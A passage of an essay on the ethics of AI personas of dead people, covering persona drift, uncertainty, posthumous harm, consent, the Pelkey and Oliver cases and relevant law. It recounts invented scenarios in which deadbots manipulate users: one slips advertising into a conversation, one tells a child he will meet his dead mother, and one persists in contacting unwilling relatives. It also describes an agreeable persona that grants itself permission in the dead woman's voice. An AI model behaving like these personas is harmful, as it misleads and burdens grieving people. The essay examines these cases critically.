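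That makes the third reading a poor basis for a decision. Anyone who wants to sell can say that Ruth would eventually have agreed, and nobody can prove them wrong. It may still be worth imagining what she would have come to want, as many bereaved people do, but if her children decided on that basis, they would be following an imagined version of her.

### Should the persona keep up with the world?

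A *frozen* persona uses only what Ruth left behind, while an *updating* persona also takes in what has happened since. Builders can give an updating persona new facts but keep their account of her values fixed, or they can let its character change, for example by treating every new conversation as part of its life. Keeping the values fixed makes sense if the question is what Ruth would want given today's facts. Builders who let the character change are trying to continue her life past the point where it ended.

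Anna can correct her persona when it drifts away from her, but Ruth can't do that for hers. Suppose that in each simulated year, the persona has a 5% chance of abandoning a given view of Ruth's. The chance that it still holds the view is about 60% after ten years and about 21% after thirty. The living Ruth might have changed her mind just as often, but there is no reason to expect the same changes. Since most of the persona's new experience would come from talking to her children, it might gradually come to agree with them.

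A frozen persona can still give outdated advice, for example by assuming a house is dry after its cellar has flooded. It can also change even if nobody touches the archive. If the operator replaces the underlying language model, the new model may interpret the same messages differently. Someone would have to keep the old model running to prevent this, or ask the persona a fixed set of questions before and after each replacement to detect it.

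Earp and colleagues argue that a P4 could be more useful than an old directive because it can respond to the patient's actual situation. This is an advantage if the model uses new information as she would. Zhang and Ma's digital twins hardly changed their predictions in response to pandemic news, so telling a persona about the flood may not be enough to make it respond as she would.

The safest compromise is probably to freeze the archive and the account of Ruth's values, and add later facts one at a time where everyone can see them. Her children could ask for advice with and without the repair estimate, or describe the damage in two different ways. If a small change in wording reversed the advice, they should trust neither answer.

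### How a persona should say that it doesn't know

A persona of Ruth, a retired teacher, can sound equally sure when it says "I'd sell it, love", whether it is relying on one of her letters or on what most retired teachers would do. It should speak as Ruth only when repeating something she said, and should give the date. When it infers her view, it should switch to the third person, for example by saying that Ruth worried about money in several letters and might therefore have considered the offer. If it has no relevant evidence, it should say so rather than fill the gap with one of her favourite phrases.

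A persona can be much more useful if it declines to answer when it lacks good evidence, even if its predictions are no more accurate. Suppose it is asked 100 questions. It has good evidence on 40 and predicts 90% of those correctly, but only 55% of the other 60. If it answers them all with equal confidence, it is right 69% of the time, about as often as a human surrogate. If it answers only the 40, the family gets 36 right answers and four wrong ones, and knows it must decide the other 60 without a prediction of what the person would want.

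The persona would need to identify which questions belong to the 40. Builders could test this by hiding some of Ruth's known answers and having the persona predict each one and state its confidence. About nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right. But a persona that passes this test on questions about food and politics may still be overconfident about the flood, so its builders should make it more cautious when a question is unlike any in the test.

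Sometimes the persona should hold back even if it is confident. If the children ask what Ruth would want and the three readings lead to different answers, it should ask which one they mean before it advises them. If they are divided and want it to cast their mother's vote, it can tell them what she said about the house but should leave the vote to them, unless she asked for it to have one.

People who can still answer can avoid some of this. Ballantyne and Style suggest that a P4 could fill in someone's advance directive for her to approve or edit while she has capacity, and Earp and colleagues welcome the idea. Anna could ask her persona to draft what she would want done about her home and her care, then cross out whatever it got wrong. She could also write down whether her answers should still stand if the facts change, and who should decide when they don't cover what has happened.

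## Do the wishes of the dead still count, including the wish not to be imitated?

Anna's instructions will matter only if people still have a reason to follow them after she dies. Ruth left such an instruction when she told her sister that no machine should speak as her. If Ruth's children use the persona anyway, she will never find out, feel hurt or complain. They might conclude that they can't be doing anything to her.

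### Is anyone left to harm?

The Greek philosopher Epicurus gave the classic argument for that conclusion in a letter about the fear of death. He argued that death is nothing to us, because it hasn't come while we exist and we no longer exist once it has. The same reasoning applies to anything that happens after death. Harm needs a victim, and if Ruth stopped existing when she died, she wasn't there to be harmed when the company built her persona. Building it can't have harmed her while she was alive either, because nothing done after her death can change what happened during her life.

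An Epicurean can deny that anyone can harm Ruth, because she no longer exists, without believing that what people don't know can't hurt them. If a woman's friends mock her behind her back, she may never feel the effects, but an Epicurean can still agree that they harm her, because she exists when they do it.

In *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984), the philosopher George Pitcher replied that talk about a dead person can refer either to her remains, which have no interests, or to the woman who lived, whom he called the ante-mortem person. The woman who lived had desires and interests, and an event that defeats the important ones is a misfortune for her, even if it happens after her death.

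To show that this doesn't require causes to work backwards, Pitcher imagined the world blowing up during the term of the president after Ronald Reagan. The explosion would make it true, even during Reagan's term, that he was the second-to-last president, but it wouldn't change anything he did. In the same way, the persona would make it true that Ruth, while she was talking to her sister, was a woman whose wish her family would ignore.

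Joel Feinberg adopted this account in *Harm to Others* (1984), where he defined harm as a setback to someone's interests. This led him to an odd view of timing, on which Ruth was in a harmed condition from the moment she acquired the interest her children would later defeat, although nobody could have known it then.

Sceptics reject the whole approach. Ernest Partridge argued in 1981 that interests can't outlive the person who has them, because nothing matters to a dead person. In *On Harming the Dead* (1987), Joan Callahan suggested that people feel they can harm the dead partly because they picture them as they were when alive. James Stacey Taylor, in *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics* (2012), held that events after a person's death can't affect her. A sceptic can accept Pitcher's example and still point out that being the second-to-last president wouldn't have made Reagan's term go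 any worse.

In *Dead Wrong* (2019), David Boonin argues that people can be harmed by what happens after they die. Suppose a woman deceives her husband for years, and he never finds out or suffers any ill effects. Most people would say that she harmed him. If so, Boonin argues, defeating someone's desire can be enough to harm him, even if it never affects his experience. It is then hard to see why defeating his desires after his death couldn't harm him too.

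A sceptic could deny that the wife harmed her husband, which few people would accept, or argue that an event can only harm someone who exists when it happens. The second reply is more plausible, but the sceptic must then explain why existing at the time matters so much if the event doesn't affect the victim's experience either way.

A different weakness in Boonin's argument is that people have desires about almost everything. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a serious illness, hoping that she recovers, and never hearing of her again. If she does recover, it is hard to believe that his own life has gone better. Many philosophers therefore count only desires about a person's own life. Ruth's wish that the house never be sold might not pass this test, because it was partly about her family and a building. Her wish that no machine should speak as her was plainly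 about herself, so it has a better claim to matter after her death.

### If the sceptics are right

Even if nobody can harm Ruth, her children may have reasons to respect her wish. Partridge's reason was that living people benefit from a practice of honouring the wishes of the dead. Anna can plan her funeral, her bequests and the future of her own persona only if she expects others to cooperate. This argument supports public rules better than it supports private restraint, because one family that quietly ignored one wish would hardly damage the practice.

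Other reasons apply in private too. If Ruth's sister promised to stop the company, she has a promise to keep. Living relatives can also suffer. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) describes how fans of the late Chinese singer Qiao Renliang made an AI avatar of him without asking his parents, who were outraged and said that it "exposed scars". But neither reason would protect Ruth if her sister had promised nothing and the whole family liked the persona.

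A further reason is that many people seem to believe they owe the dead something. As evidence, Buben (2025), in *Digital Replacement of the Dead*, observes that many people find it distasteful when someone starts dating very soon after a spouse dies. Buben distinguishes recollection, which keeps people aware of whom they have lost, from replacement, which substitutes something that can play the same part. The philosopher Patrick Stokes objects to replacement on roughly Kantian grounds, because it treats the dead as a means to our own ends.

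Critics doubt that this happens. Nora Freya Lindemann finds it implausible that an avatar could make her forget that her mother had died, and Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler think mourners know they are engaging in a kind of make-believe. Buben replies that replacement doesn't require confusion. Ruth's children could know she was dead and still use the persona to get the advice she used to give, which would leave them with less to miss.

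That reply is sound but incomplete, because Ruth might have wanted to be useful to her children. A mother who records advice for her family hopes they will use it, and they don't treat her merely as a means when they do. Whether the persona uses Ruth or carries out her wishes depends on what she agreed to.

The dispute about harm affects how much Ruth's refusal matters, but not whether the persona goes against it. Both sides can agree that the persona exists even though she asked that there be none.

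### When the original said no

Ruth objected to any machine speaking as her, so better data can't solve this problem. If she had complained only that an early version made her sound foolish, the company could have improved it. A more faithful imitation would violate her wish more completely. Such a persona would not be aligned with her, whatever else it got right about her.

Her children might answer that she also loved them and would have dropped her objection if the persona could save them from an expensive mistake. This would be a serious argument if only the persona could help them. But a system that quoted her messages or described her in the third person could give them nearly all the same help without speaking as her.

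That solution assumes that Ruth objected to the imitation and not to people reading her messages. Spitale and Germani point out that someone might not mind her family reading her diary after her death but object to an AI using it to make new statements in her name. Ruth's sister may remember what prompted the remark. If Ruth had just seen an advertisement with a dead actor in it, she probably had imitation in mind. If she had just learned that a company wanted access to her old messages, she may have wanted them left alone.

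She may also have misunderstood the technology, or changed her mind later without telling anyone. Those are reasons to look for more evidence, but the possibility that she changed her mind isn't evidence that she did. The children could also decide that something else matters more than her wish, as people sometimes do with funeral instructions they can't afford to follow. If they do, they should admit that they are overriding her and not claim that she would have approved.

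### Asking the persona for permission

Suppose the company suggests asking the persona, and it answers in Ruth's voice that she was only joking with her sister and would be delighted to help. This would count as her permission only if the persona had the authority to speak for her on the question and was right about her.

The children are trying to obtain Ruth's authority, so the persona can't already have it. A stranger can't become Ruth's agent by signing his own letter of appointment in her name, however well he imitates her signature. The persona's accuracy doesn't help either, because if the archive contains a message in which Ruth welcomed the idea of a persona, the children can rely on that message instead of the persona's opinion, and without such a message the persona is guessing.

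The guess may be worth little. Say there is a 40% chance that Ruth would have agreed. A persona with an agreeable host system might say yes 90% of the time if she would have agreed and 70% of the time if she would have refused. Its "yes" then raises the probability to:

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 46%

A much better predictor could raise the accuracy further, but as with medical treatment, correctly predicting that someone would have consented isn't the same as having their consent. And if the children asked a persona that speaks as Ruth, they would already be doing what she may have refused.

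A "no" would deserve more attention, because it would give the children grounds to stop using the persona, at least until they had better evidence. Either the persona is accurate and Ruth didn't want it to exist, or it has misrepresented her on an important question, which is a reason not to trust it on others.

Anna is alive, so she could avoid the circle by authorising her persona in writing to advise her children after her death and to decide whether to talk to her grandchildren as well. Its agreement to talk to them would then carry some weight, because Anna had given it that decision. But it still couldn't give itself the authority to sell her life story.

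### Consent on both sides

Other people's consent matters as well as the original's. *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) distinguishes three roles: the *data donor*, whose data goes into the deadbot; the *data recipient*, who holds that data after the donor's death; and the *service interactant*, who talks to the deadbot. The paper uses three invented services to show how their interests can conflict.

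In the first, Bianca uploads messages from her grandmother, Laura, to an app called MaNana. Laura died before such services were widely known, so she never had a chance to agree or refuse. The deadbot imitates Laura's accent and typing errors well. But Bianca uses the free version, which has advertisements, and one evening, while Bianca is cooking carbonara from Laura's recipe, the deadbot tells her to order it from a delivery service. Bianca feels she has disrespected Laura's memory and wants to say goodbye properly, but the app lets her delete only her own account, not the deadbot.

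In the second, a dying mother, Anna (not Ruth's daughter), helps build a deadbot of herself for her eight-year-old son, Sam. She trains it and corrects its replies, so the donor's consent is very clear. But the deadbot, a product called Paren't, tells Sam that his mother will always be there for him and begins to describe how they will soon meet in person.

In the third scenario, Henry secretly makes a deadbot with a service called Stay and names his adult children, Rebecca and Simon, as the people it should contact. After Henry's funeral, Simon ignores the invitation and receives a stream of reminders, some from the deadbot. Rebecca finds the deadbot comforting at first, then exhausting. The company refuses to switch it off because Henry paid for twenty years in advance.

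Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose a principle of *mutual consent*. The donor should have agreed to the deadbot, and the people meant to talk to it should agree before anyone introduces them to it. They also recommend adults-only access, clear warnings about risks, and a dignified way to retire a deadbot.

Henry's consent can't settle everything. He was entitled to decide whether a machine could speak as him, but not to claim his children's attention for twenty years. He made the deadbot as a loving farewell, and a father with that aim would probably have wanted it to stop once it was wearing his daughter out. If so, cancelling the contract would respect his reasons better than keeping to its terms.

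The principle is harder to apply to someone like Laura. Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi have proposed banning services from recreating family members and friends without the donor's consent. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think a ban is unfeasible, partly because companies would struggle to verify consent. They suggest that the service should instead ask the customer questions, such as whether the dead person ever talked about how they wanted to be remembered.

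Such questions could make a thoughtful customer pause, but they wouldn't have helped Ruth, because her children could truthfully answer that she had never mentioned it to them. The company would do better to ask who else was close to her and wait until the family had spoken to those people. It would lose a few sales but wouldn't have to verify anything.

### Which default do people want?

Most people die without leaving instructions about personas, so a law or company needs a default. In *Digital Cloning of the Dead* (2023), Masaki Iwasaki asked 222 Americans about a fictional woman whose family and friends wanted to recreate her digitally after her death. About 58% found this acceptable if she had agreed to it while alive, and about 3% if she had refused. When asked about themselves, 59% said they didn't want to be recreated.

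The gap between 58% and 3% shows how much people care about a stated wish. It is weaker evidence about silence, since a woman who has said nothing has neither agreed nor refused. The answers people gave about themselves are more relevant there. If 59% would refuse, a default that allows personas would go against the wishes of more silent people than one that forbids them. The difference isn't large, and a survey of 222 people can't measure it precisely.

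The case for requiring consent is stronger because wrongly making a persona is harder to correct than wrongly not making one. If a family makes no persona and later finds a letter in which their mother asked for one, they can still make it. If they find a refusal after a year of conversations with a persona, they can't undo those conversations. People who want a persona also have a reason to say so, while someone who has never heard of personas has no reason to forbid one.

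### Christopher Pelkey's statement

On 13 November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, after a road-rage encounter at a traffic light in Chandler, Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At his sentencing on 1 May 2025, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI likeness of Pelkey spoke to the court. According to WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses*, the likeness began by saying it was a version of Pelkey recreated through AI.

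Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script, and AI supplied his face and voice. The Indian Express' *Sentence tossed after AI video of victim ‘forgiving’ his killer is played* reports that she, her husband and a business partner took Pelkey's voice from a YouTube video he had made after treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. They took his face from a poster at his funeral service, and digitally trimmed his beard and removed his glasses.

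The court also had better evidence of what Pelkey was like. Martinson (2025), in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*, reports that nearly 50 people sent written statements and ten spoke. According to ABC15's *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence*, Pelkey's brother read a statement that Pelkey had written, and the AI video included some real footage of him. The video's invented speech put his sister's view of his values into the first person and added no new facts about them.

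Wales seems to have been careful about this. O'Grady (2026) reports in *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* that she wanted the longest sentence the law allowed, but she kept her anger out of the script and didn't have the likeness ask for any particular sentence. She also didn't have it forgive Horcasitas, because she didn't know whether her brother would have. The likeness said only that it believed in forgiveness and in a God who forgives, and that in another life the two men could probably have been friends.

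Others didn't keep to her distinction when they described the video. The family's lawyer called it a message of forgiveness. The judge, Todd Lang, said that he loved it, called it genuine and, according to ABC15, referred to what he saw as Pelkey's forgiveness of Horcasitas. Springfield News-Sun's *AI-generated video gave victim a voice at his killer's sentencing in Arizona* also quotes Lang telling Wales that she had let her brother speak from his heart "as you saw it". So he knew that he was hearing Wales's interpretation, but apparently still credited Pelkey with a decision to forgive that she had deliberately left out.

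Lang sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, though prosecutors had asked for nine. ABC15 describes this as the presumptive, or standard, term for the offence, but some other outlets called it the maximum. His lawyers filed notice of an appeal the same day, according to the docket for the Arizona Court of Appeals' *State v. Horcasitas* (2026).

On appeal, the other side defended the video in two ways. *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026) reports the argument that the video was clearly credited as Wales's work. Prosecutors and the family's lawyer also called it an accurate representation of Pelkey's character, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. These arguments are in tension. Wales could have made her own statement in her own voice. If the video was supposed to show what Pelkey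 would have said, somebody needed a way to check it, and the defence had no meaningful chance to rebut it.

On 30 September 2026, the appeals court upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing hearing. It found that the genuine footage was permissible, but that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and his own opinions. KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026) reports that prosecutors have since taken the case to the state's Supreme Court, so the ruling may not be final.

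The appeals court's phrase describes a problem that any first-person persona can cause. But the judges were protecting Horcasitas's right to a fair hearing, not Pelkey's right to control his own voice. If the video had appeared on a memorial website instead, this reasoning would have given nobody grounds to object, whatever Pelkey would have wanted.

### Joaquin Oliver's persona

Joaquin Oliver was 17 when a gunman killed him and 16 other people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. His parents became campaigners for gun control and later had an AI version of him made. Spitale and Germani report that they first used it privately, to hear their son's voice again. In 2025, the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed it in public. The parents also used an AI version of their son to address members of Congress (Index on Censorship, *Do the dead have free expression?*, 2025).

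There is some evidence that Oliver shared their cause. After his death, his family published a school assignment from when he was about 12, in which he argued for universal background checks on gun buyers. This is more direct evidence of his views than anything the Arizona court heard about Pelkey's attitude to Horcasitas. But he was a child writing for school, and he was supporting one policy, so the assignment doesn't justify speaking for him on guns in general.

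Campaigners prepared the messages to Congress in advance, while a language model composed the replies in the interview. When Acosta asked how to prevent gun violence, the persona recommended stronger gun laws, mental health support and community engagement. Oliver might well have agreed, but so would millions of other people, and an ordinary chatbot could have given the same answer without knowing anything about him.

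Index on Censorship notes that the technology didn't exist when Oliver died, so he could not have foreseen or consented to this use. His parents have a strong claim to tell his story, and they can argue for gun control in their own names with great authority. When the persona argues for it, listeners may also take the argument as his testimony. A clearer version would play his own words from the assignment and leave arguments about current legislation to his parents.

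### What the law protects

Few laws take into account whether the dead person agreed to be imitated. In the United States, the main protection comes from state laws on the *right of publicity*, which covers the use of someone's name, voice or likeness. California's Civil Code and New York's Civil Rights Law have provisions on digital replicas of the dead, and Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 extended that state's protection to simulated voices.

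| State | Whom it covers after death | For how long | Who can give permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | People whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or because they died | 70 years | Whoever received the rights from them, or close family |
| New York | Performers, and others whose likeness had commercial value, if they lived in the state when they died | 40 years | Whoever received the rights from them, or close family |
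| Tennessee | Everyone | At least 10 years, and longer if commercial use continues | The executor or heirs |

These rights work like property. Heirs can enforce them against a stranger who uses a dead singer's voice, but they can also sell permission for a use the singer would have hated. A retired teacher's likeness rarely has commercial value, so Ruth would probably have no protection in California or New York. California's definition of a digital replica also requires a recognisable voice or appearance, which a text-only persona doesn't have. In Tennessee she would have rights, but her children would inherit them.

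Someone who plans ahead can use property law to enforce a wish. The actor Robin Williams left the rights to his image to a charitable foundation through a trust that restricted their use for 25 years after his death. Most American states also let people direct, in a will or an online setting, whether an executor may see the content of their messages. Refusing access could keep some of those messages from a persona's builders, but not the copies that friends and relatives have on their phones.

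The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, doesn't cover dead people's data, as Spitale and Germani note, but member states may make their own rules. France lets people leave directions about keeping, deleting or sharing their data after death, which comes closer to protecting their wishes. German law requires relatives' consent to publish a person's picture in the ten years after death. Germany's Constitutional Court also held in 1971 that the state's duty to protect human dignity continues after a person dies. That principle protects the dead person rather than the heirs' property, but it mainly restrains serious degradation, so it might not prevent a polite persona.

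The EU's AI Act adds disclosure requirements. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, and anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must generally disclose it. Ruth's children would learn nothing from a label because they already know they are talking to an AI. A label also wouldn't mean that Ruth had agreed to the persona, just as the opening announcement in the Pelkey video didn't make the speech his.

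China's Civil Code comes closer to protecting the dead themselves. Under Article 994, if someone infringes a dead person's name, likeness, reputation or privacy, the spouse, children and parents can bring a claim. China's Personal Information Protection Law also lets close relatives consult, copy, correct or delete a dead person's data for their own legitimate purposes, unless the person arranged otherwise while alive. That exception directly recognizes the person's own wishes, but it concerns access to data rather than imitation.

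Even so, the order in which relatives may sue would leave Ruth unprotected. Under Article 994, brothers and sisters can sue only if there is no surviving spouse, child or parent. Ruth's children are alive, and they want to use the persona. Her sister, the only person who heard her refuse, could not sue.
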